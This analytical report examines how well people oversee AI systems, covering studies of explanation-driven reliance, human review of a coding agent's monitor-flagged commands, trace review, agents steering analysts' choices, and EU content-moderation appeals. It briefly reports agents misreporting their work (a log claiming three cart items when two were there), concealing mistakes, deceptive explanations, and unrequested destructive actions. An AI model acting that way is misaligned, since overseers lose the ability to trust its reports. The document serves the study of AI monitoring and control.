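In a larger experiment, people placed the extra trust in wrong predictions at least as much as in right ones. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

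Neutral explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often than no explanation did, but no style of explanation clearly changed their accuracy. In the groups with explanations, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. Marusich and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which reviewers of blocked commands often never find out. That feedback should have helped participants work out when to distrust the AI.

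In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 judgments from 589 people and found that deceptive AI explanations persuaded them more than honest ones. A monitor's honest mistake isn't deception, but the result shows that an explanation's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its truth.

Inconsistencies in an explanation, by contrast, can help a reviewer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. But when the explanations contained inconsistencies, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with consistent explanations or no explanation. A reviewer therefore has some reason to distrust a rationale that contradicts itself, but little reason to be reassured by a consistent one.

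#### Overriding the verdicts that look improper

An explanation can also change which verdicts people override without making those choices better. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl. Participants read short biographies and saw an AI's prediction of whether each person was a teacher or a professor, with the words behind the prediction highlighted. Some of those words were related to the job, such as "research", and others were related to gender, such as "she".

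People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a prediction of someone's job when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the ones they made when the explanation highlighted words about the job. Gender is a bad reason to call someone a teacher, but the person may still be a teacher. Similarly, a deletion may still be dangerous when the monitor gives a bad reason for blocking it.

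Together, these experiments support the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, in which explanations made people defer slightly more but didn't clearly help them tell right advice from wrong. They don't rule out that explanations can help, because in most of them checking an explanation took about as much work as judging the case without it.

### When an explanation makes errors easier to find

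Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments on the effort of checking an AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave online workers mazes of varying difficulty and an AI's suggestion for the correct exit. Some workers saw no explanation, while others received turn-by-turn directions or a picture of the maze with the AI's route highlighted. In the clearest version, the route changed colour where it ran through a wall.

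Turn-by-turn directions never reduced overreliance, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. Highlighted routes made no difference on easy mazes, since people could find the exit themselves. On hard mazes, highlighted routes that showed the AI crossing a wall did reduce overreliance, and clearer pictures reduced it more. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a correct answer.

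These results fit the inequality above. A coloured route reduces the effort a check takes, *k*, and raises the chance that it exposes an error, *s*. A bonus raises *L*. Directions that take as long to follow as the maze takes to solve change none of these, so the worker can still reasonably accept the suggestion without checking it.

#### Arguments that a reader can follow

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped a lot in one kind of task but not in another. They ran two further experiments, with 20 people for each type of help. In one, people solved the same kind of visual puzzle as before, and in the other they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time in both. The table shows how often people accepted its right answers and how often they replaced a wrong one with the right answer.

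| Task | Help beyond the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | None | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
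| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations improved both figures. People who saw them answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, more than the AI did alone. On the visual puzzles, people who saw explanations had the lowest correction rate, but the differences between types of help were not statistically reliable.

The effort of checking could explain the contrast. A reader can follow a logical argument and notice a step that doesn't hold, but a verbal description of shapes may be harder to check than the picture. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure that effort, however, and the explanations may have helped by teaching people how to solve the question. The groups were also small, and the paper reports the same test statistic for two different outcomes on the logic questions, so one of the two values may be a copying error.

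#### Evidence without a conclusion

An experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to a reviewer's work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for evidence on each sentence, selected quotations, written out its reasoning and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this material. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

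People who saw only the search results and quotations, not the fact-checker's verdict, judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised scores to between 84% and 86% when the verdict was right. But when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also suggests that evidence helps, since links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones.

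Jain and colleagues ran another round after the participants had gained practice. By then, people without help had become much more accurate, and quotations no longer made a clear difference. The full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate than they were without help. Experienced reviewers may therefore gain less from a rationale than the novices in most of these experiments.

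#### Arguments on both sides

Arguments against a verdict could make its weaknesses easier to find. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested this in a setting close to content moderation in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). They had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the legal provision each post broke. One group saw a single suggested provision with a rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. Each person with AI help handled one illegal post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong.

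| AI help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The wrongful overturn rate (*w* in this report) was 13.3% with one suggestion and 18.0% with arguments on both sides, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of errors that people corrected rose by 28 points, far too much to be due to chance. The most damaging errors were near misses, where the AI favoured a provision that closely resembled the right one. People rejected irrelevant provisions more easily.

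At these rates, the single suggestion produces more right answers than the other kind of help only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale, since nobody saw a suggestion without one. People may have accepted wrong suggestions because the interface had already highlighted them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include a group that saw only the AI's answer. They gave high school graduates exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them to solve, and asked whether the AI's answer was correct. Half of the AI's answers were correct. The table shows correct and wrongful overturn rates calculated from their published figures.

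| What people saw with the answer | *c* | *w* | *c* − *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 46.7% | 39.1% | 7.6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 41.7% | 25.0% | 16.7 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 47.9% | 35.4% | 12.5 points |
| AI's full reasoning | 44.8% | 24.0% | 20.8 points |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by *c* − *w*, however, the AI's full reasoning helped just as much. It made people reject fewer right answers, while arguments on both sides also made them reject more wrong ones. Each group had only about 25 people and made about 190 judgments, so even the largest difference in the last column could be due to chance.

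Other results suggest that showing people more than one side isn't enough by itself. In the fact-checking experiment, two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's preferred answer was right, but didn't rise significantly where it was wrong. In some of those cases both answers may have been wrong, so neither explanation would have supported the right one.

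### Whether a monitor's rationale is cheap to check

None of these experiments gave people a monitor's rationale for blocking an agent's command, but the results suggest that it may matter how much work a reviewer must do to find out that a rationale is wrong. The table compares four possible rationales for blocking the deletion of remote branches. The outside reviewer can see the full log, including the list of branches, but cannot question the user.

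| Rationale | Check by the user | Check by an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "Line 212 lists old-billing, updated yesterday, which the deletion pattern matches." | Read one line and compare it with the pattern | Read one line and compare it with the pattern |
| "The user never approved deleting remote branches." | Recall or reread her own messages | Read every message from the user |
| "The user probably meant only local branches." | Recall what she meant | Nothing in the log settles it |
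| "The agent is trying to hide an earlier mistake." | Look for signs in the agent's actions | Look for signs in the agent's actions |

The rationale that cites line 212 most resembles the coloured route in the maze. If the line isn't there, or the pattern doesn't match the branch, either reviewer can see the error at once. The citation saves the most work when the log is long, as in METR's Hugging Face investigation. But a citation is useful only if it is accurate. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that their quotations matched the web pages word for word, whereas a language model that writes a rationale freely might misquote the log.

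Codex's monitor could write that rationale, but Claude Code's usually couldn't, because it is never given the list of branches. The reasons it can give instead are often harder for an outsider to check.

How easily a reader can check a claim about intention depends on who the reader is. The user can refute "The user probably meant only local branches" faster than she could read any log, because she knows what she meant. An outside reviewer can judge only whether the claim sounds likely, much like the students who couldn't solve the exam problems. The reviewer might do better to ask the user than to think harder about the rationale.

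Neither reviewer can directly check what the agent was trying to do. They could check a claim that the agent deleted a log file just after a failed test, and then decide whether concealment is the best explanation. If the rationale gives only the conclusion, they have to find such actions themselves. Even then, they may interpret what they find the same way the monitor did. The freelancers seem to have followed GPT-4's interpretation in this way when they researched its answers.

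The maze picture showed the AI's whole route, including the place where it went through a wall, whereas a monitor's rationale contains the evidence the monitor selected to support its verdict. A citation can therefore make the monitor's claim easy to check without helping the reviewer find its mistake. Suppose line 212 is accurate, but line 340 shows that the team has already copied everything in old-billing to another branch and no longer needs it. A reviewer who checks only line 212 will confirm that the rationale is true and uphold a false flag.

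The quotations in the fact-checking experiment also had an uneven effect, mainly helping people avoid overturning correct verdicts. If the hidden verdicts were a monitor's flags, and 60 of 100 were right, people without help would wrongly overturn about 17 of the 60 right flags and uphold about 15 of the 40 false ones. With quotations, they would wrongly overturn about 12 and uphold about 14. If citations from a log worked the same way, they would mainly keep reviewers from releasing dangerous commands and would do little to help them recognise false flags.

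Even with the quotations, *c* was only about three times *w* (64.0% against 20.7%). At those rates, reviewers would reduce total errors only if fewer than about 76% of the monitor's flags were right.

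## How well people catch dangerous agent actions

Participants in these experiments judged puzzles, exam answers and social media posts. In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial that comes closer to the branch example, because its participants had to approve or reject a coding agent's commands. No monitor helped them, so the results show how well people do alone.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

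Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They approved the agent's commands as they worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

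Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected six that the monitor allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejects | 137 | 6 | 143 |
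| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column of 116 dangerous commands that the monitor allowed matters most for a company that wants a person as a second check. Testers caught six of these, or about 5% (with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%). They would have caught about 16 at the 13.6% rate they achieved across all the dangerous commands. They caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the monitor had already blocked.

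If people's mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, a result as low as six would occur less than 1% of the time. Most likely, the commands that the monitor classified as harmless also looked harmless to people. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two unusual ones could explain the overlap.

If *m* is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor misses, and *s* the share of those misses that a person catches, the two together miss

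*m*(1 − *s*).

In this trial, *m* is 11.0% and *s* is 5.2%, so adding a human reviewer lowers the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. The reviewer would have to read every command the monitor allows. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, she would read nearly 9,900 commands and catch, on average, about half of one dangerous action.

The 800 commands in the other corner of the table are harder to interpret. If users had the final say over blocked commands and decided as these testers did, they would release 85% of those the monitor had rightly blocked. That figure probably overestimates the wrongful overturn rate, *w*, because the testers didn't know that a monitor had objected. Testers who saw "Blocked by classifier" beside a command would probably have looked harder at it or deferred to the monitor.

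People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when that command appeared. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among the late cases. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

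If a monitor sends few actions to human reviewers, they avoid a long run of routine prompts, but the trial doesn't show how carefully people examine rare prompts.

### How far the trial's result extends

The comparison used only dangerous commands, so a tester who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The trial therefore doesn't show how well people correct false flags or whether the testers distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. To show the second, Anthropic would also have to report how often the testers rejected the routine prompts.

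Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of permission prompts, which is a rough substitute for the testers' rejection rate on routine commands. If the testers rejected routine commands at that rate, they were four or five times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a routine one. After 50 prompts, the rates would be 5% for dangerous commands and 3% for routine ones, so the testers would barely have distinguished the two.

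The testers also had little to lose. A developer working on her own project would recognise the name of the live database and be harmed by losing it, so she might well catch more than 13.6%. However, real commands can be harder to judge because the danger is not always visible. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the trial, describes a package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running its tests. The download program steals data, but a person reading the command would see an ordinary setup step.

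Anthropic was testing its own product. It decided which commands counted as dangerous and wrote the policy its monitor applies, so the monitor had an advantage wherever a tester's idea of danger differed from the company's. These weaknesses could change both figures a good deal, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 75-percentage-point gap between them.

Anthropic found a gap in the same direction in real use, though the evidence is weaker. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

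Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety system may not flag both kinds of session equally often. Even in a manually approved session, a person may not have seen the harmful command. By June, about half of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

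### Approving commands but rejecting plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex and pay more attention to plans.

The approval rate alone is poor evidence of carelessness. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all commands, more than users approve now. The trial is better evidence because Anthropic knew the right answer for each planted command.

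Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a permission prompt. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another library or wants a smaller change, but at a permission prompt she decides only whether one command may run. If many plans need changes and few commands do, a user who reads both with equal care will still reject far more plans.

Users may also read plans more carefully than prompts, because a session can produce dozens or hundreds of prompts but usually needs few plans. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what she wanted, whereas to judge a command that deletes branches, she has to work out which branches its pattern matches. In the inequality for when checking is worthwhile (*e* × *s* × *L* > *k*), *e*, the chance that there is something she would change, and *s*, the chance that a check finds it, are both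 probably higher for a plan.

Users also have another reason to object to plans, because a plan is easy to change before work begins, whereas rejecting a command interrupts a task under way. People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. Anthropic's figures can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to plant comparable mistakes in plans and commands, then count how many of each users caught.

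### Finding errors in an agent's finished work

Many users let an agent run and later review its trace, a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review traces. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser under a person's supervision. The participants were all employees of a large technology company, and each study had only 12, so the percentages below are imprecise.

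In one study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any point. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. On another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two.

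Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising a trace. Participants saw a finished task with the agent's answer and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
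| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each format came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the ranking, but the participants' comments support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but not how well the agent carried out each step. A rationale that lists sensible checks could mislead reviewers in the same way, since the list doesn't show whether the monitor did them properly.

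The final study tested a new interface that linked the checklist to the full trace. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They rejected two of the 24 right answers with the old interface and none with the new one, which accounts for the whole gain. In this report's terms, *c* stayed at 54% and *w* fell from 8% to zero.

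When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

The green ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. Participants often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. They had a web browser, and many did the task themselves, though several said they wouldn't bother to in everyday life.

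Even so, these participants caught 54% of the errors, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked their participants to decide whether each answer was right, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. A user who opens a list of blocked commands is more like Grunde-McLaughlin's participants, because she knows from the block that something may be wrong.

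### Choices with more than one reasonable answer

Some of the agent's choices in these tasks weren't clearly mistakes. For example, it assumed that the family visiting the aquarium did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that examined who settles such questions when an expert works with an agent.

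For the underlying paper, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts worked with Claude Code and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. On the way, they had to make four choices:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare changes over time or to compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments;
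- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on all members;
- whether to count every farm equally or give larger producers more weight.

Both options in each choice were defensible. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and another coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

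The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean that the agent had no influence. Of the analysts who had already taken a position before the agent disagreed, 60% switched. The agent gave its view first on 77% of the choices, and on 39% the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's favoured recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the four earlier choices largely determined the estimate that the analysts based their advice on. In an unplanned analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

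Following the agent did not necessarily make the work worse. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the 55% figure comes from only 11 analysts, who had chosen to work without AI. Other differences between the groups may therefore explain much of the gap. Neither option was wrong in any of the four choices, so *c* and *w* do not apply to them, and the trial measures how much people defer to an agent, not how often they are right to do so.

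The agent had instructions to take a side, so an ordinary agent may argue less forcefully for its view. It would still have a view, though, since an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The study also used a single task with invented data. Its analysts were new to agriculture, which makes them more like an outside reviewer than like the user in the branch example.

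The analysts' accounts of their work rarely revealed the agent's influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully capture its influence.

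A company that audits its reviewers by reading their written explanations would face the same difficulty. Suppose a reviewer upholds the block and writes that the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. She may have compared the pattern with the list of branches and agreed with the monitor, or she may have repeated the monitor's rationale without checking.

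## What appeals against content-moderation decisions show

OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about how often users overrule the monitors in their coding agents. Online platforms must disclose much more, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) gives people in the EU a right to contest decisions about their posts and accounts. The resulting records cover many millions of appeals.

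In December 2025, for instance, a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. Both nipples in the photo were blurred, as Meta, Facebook's owner, requires. An outside body recommended restoring the photo for adult users, and Meta did so in March 2026. In this report's terms, the removal was a false flag that a reviewer corrected.

### From a statement of reasons to an outside body

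A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain: the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, the rule or law it applied and why the content falls under it, and the ways to appeal. No comparable rule sets out what a rationale from Claude Code or Codex must contain.

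Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform itself. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the complaint system must help users submit "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated complaints". Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which platforms may not make by automated means alone. These rules still allow a person to confirm a machine's recommendation after a quick look.

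Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body. The body must be independent of both sides and may not link its members' pay to the outcome. It normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind the platform.

The platform can refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. This implies that the user can start a new dispute if the platform removes a restored post again under a different rule. As with the family denied public housing, winning on one ground leaves any other grounds in place.

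### How often appeals succeed

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a later figure, compiled from the largest platforms' reports. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, publishes its own figure. The table lists these figures alongside results from outside bodies.

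| Type of appeal | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, all platforms | First two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal, largest platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Internal, Tumblr users | July to December 2025 | 7,423 | 47% |
| Outside bodies, cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
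| Outside bodies, largest platforms | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |

The difference between 30% and 39.1% does not show that platforms became less accurate, because the later figure counts partial reversals and leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes. Automattic reports that 42% of Tumblr appeals succeeded, but excluding 865 duplicates from the total raises the share to 47%.

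The number of complaints also limits how much attention each can get. The 45.3 million complaints come to about 246,000 a day. If a person spent two minutes on each, the platforms would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. The published totals don't include how long reviewers spent or what they looked at.

#### Decisions made without the content

Appeals Centre Europe, the outside body in the photographer's case, asks the platform for the disputed content and compares it with the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. (For posts that a platform left up, it can sometimes use the link the user supplied.)

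Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* records that between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193 after reviewing the content, a reversal rate of 59%. This rate excludes another 7,378 default decisions, because nobody judged whether those posts broke the rules. Counting them as reversals would raise the rate to 88%.

Tech Policy Press (2025) combined the two kinds of decision when it described the Centre's first report, in which the Centre had found against platforms in over three quarters of 1,500 disputes. Default decisions may also explain part of the 85.5% in the table. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that stronger cases reach outside bodies, or that platforms judge themselves too leniently. But if platforms counted default decisions as losses, the percentage could be high without either being true.

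The 59% itself combines several kinds of dispute.

| What the user contested | Cases reviewed with the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Decision to leave a post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Nearly three quarters of the reviewed cases were about posts that a platform had left up, which are possible misses. The removal cases, where the figure was 52%, are more like a user contesting a monitor's flag.

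Posts that a platform wrongly leaves up can reach a reviewer because other people see and report them. A coding agent's user has no similar warning when the monitor lets a dangerous command run. But appeals cover only the misses that somebody noticed and chose to pursue. Three civil society organisations brought over 1,000 of the reviewed cases, many of them to document patterns of hate speech, and won 68%. That figure doesn't measure how often platforms wrongly leave posts up, because the organisations chose which posts to contest.

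Disputes over account suspensions show how much a reviewer depends on the evidence. Over 5,000 eligible users contested a suspension, but the Centre received the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. Meta sent it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the content, or sent something else, such as the user's profile bio.

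In two cases TikTok did send the content, and the Centre could not have told the right suspension from the wrong one by the name of the rule alone. TikTok had suspended a Dutch user under its rules on violence and crime. The user's post praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, so the Centre upheld the suspension. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user under its rules on hate speech, but that user's post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. The Centre recommended restoring the post and removing the penalty, and TikTok did both.

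The 35% overturn rate is therefore weak evidence about the other suspensions. If the Centre had seen the content in all 5,000 cases, its overturn rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 98%, depending on how it would have decided the cases it didn't review. Platforms may also find it easier to supply content in some kinds of case than in others, so the reviewed cases may not be a random sample.

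This problem affects more than one body. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, carried out by an outside contractor, lists the exchange of case information as one of five areas where the system has problems. Another is whether platforms carry out the decisions. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had followed its decisions on the three organisations' complaints.

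A platform can consider an outside body's decision and still reject it, somewhat as the monitor in Codex can reject a user's approval. There will therefore be more decisions against the platform than posts restored to users.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA to a "self-graded error rate". The reversal rate can differ greatly from the overall error rate, because users choose which decisions to appeal and are more likely to contest wrong ones.

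Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal half of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones, and a perfect reviewer decides every appeal.

| | Removals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Right removals | 900 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 50 |

The reviewer reversed 50 of the 95 appealed removals, or 53%, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. The reviewer made no mistakes, but nobody appealed 50 of the 100 wrong removals, so the correct overturn rate across all wrong removals is 50%.

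More generally, let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *a*₁ the share of wrong removals that users appeal and *a*₀ the share of right removals that they appeal. If reviewers overturn a share *c* of the wrong removals that reach them and a share *w* of the right ones, then

reversal rate = (*e a*₁*c* + (1 − *e*)*a*₀*w*) / (*e a*₁ + (1 − *e*)*a*₀).

Platforms publish the result on the left. A researcher would need all four of the other quantities to calculate *e*. The next table shows how systems can perform differently but have similar reversal rates.

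| Removals that are wrong | Wrong removals appealed | Right removals appealed | Reviewer | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | Perfect | 53% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | Tosses a coin | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | Perfect | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | Perfect | 85% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | Perfect | 22% |

The first three rows would look almost identical in a transparency report, even though the reviewer contributes nothing in the second row and the platform makes a tenth as many mistakes in the third. The last two rows have the same platform and perfect reviewer as the first, but users with weak cases appeal less often in one and more often in the other.

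If the reversals are correct, their number gives a minimum for the error rate. In the first row, 50 reversals among 1,000 removals mean that at least 5% of removals were wrong. The true figure is 10%, but nobody could find the other 50 wrong removals from the appeals.

#### What changes who appeals

The price of an appeal is one influence on *a*₀ and *a*₁. Suppose a user values getting her post back at *V*, believes she has a chance *b* of winning and must pay a fee *F* that she gets back only if she wins. Leaving aside the effort involved, an appeal is worthwhile if

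*bV* > (1 − *b*)*F*.

If a post is worth €20 to a user and the appeal fee is €10, refunded if she wins, she should appeal only if she thinks her chance of winning is better than one in three. If the appeal is free, any chance is enough. A fee should discourage people who expect to lose, and so raise the reversal rate without any change in the platform's decisions. It would also discourage people with good cases who can't judge their chances, perhaps because the platform gave them a vague reason.

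*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that helped to shape the EU's original proposal. They found, using a game that recreated the conditions of content moderation, that outside review made the platform's initial decisions more accurate. But in the experiment, the complainant paid a significant fee, which the platform refunded if the complaint succeeded, and the platform had to follow the result.

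Neither condition holds now. The final law made the decisions non-binding and allowed users to be charged only a nominal fee. Competition then drove that fee to zero at all eleven outside bodies, and platforms pay whether they win or lose. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this encourages quantity at the expense of quality. They run a working group of online platforms, and those platforms would benefit from fewer disputes, but they are right that the experiment doesn't show how well the present system works.

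Article 23 also limits appeals by requiring platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms imposed about 1.65 million such suspensions, including about 1.52 million by YouTube.

YouTube also reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints, compared with 46.2% at TikTok. Its moderation might be more accurate, it might receive more hopeless appeals, or its reviewers might be less willing to admit mistakes. The large number of suspensions for unfounded complaints is consistent with more hopeless appeals, but YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so it is also consistent with reviewers being less willing to admit mistakes.

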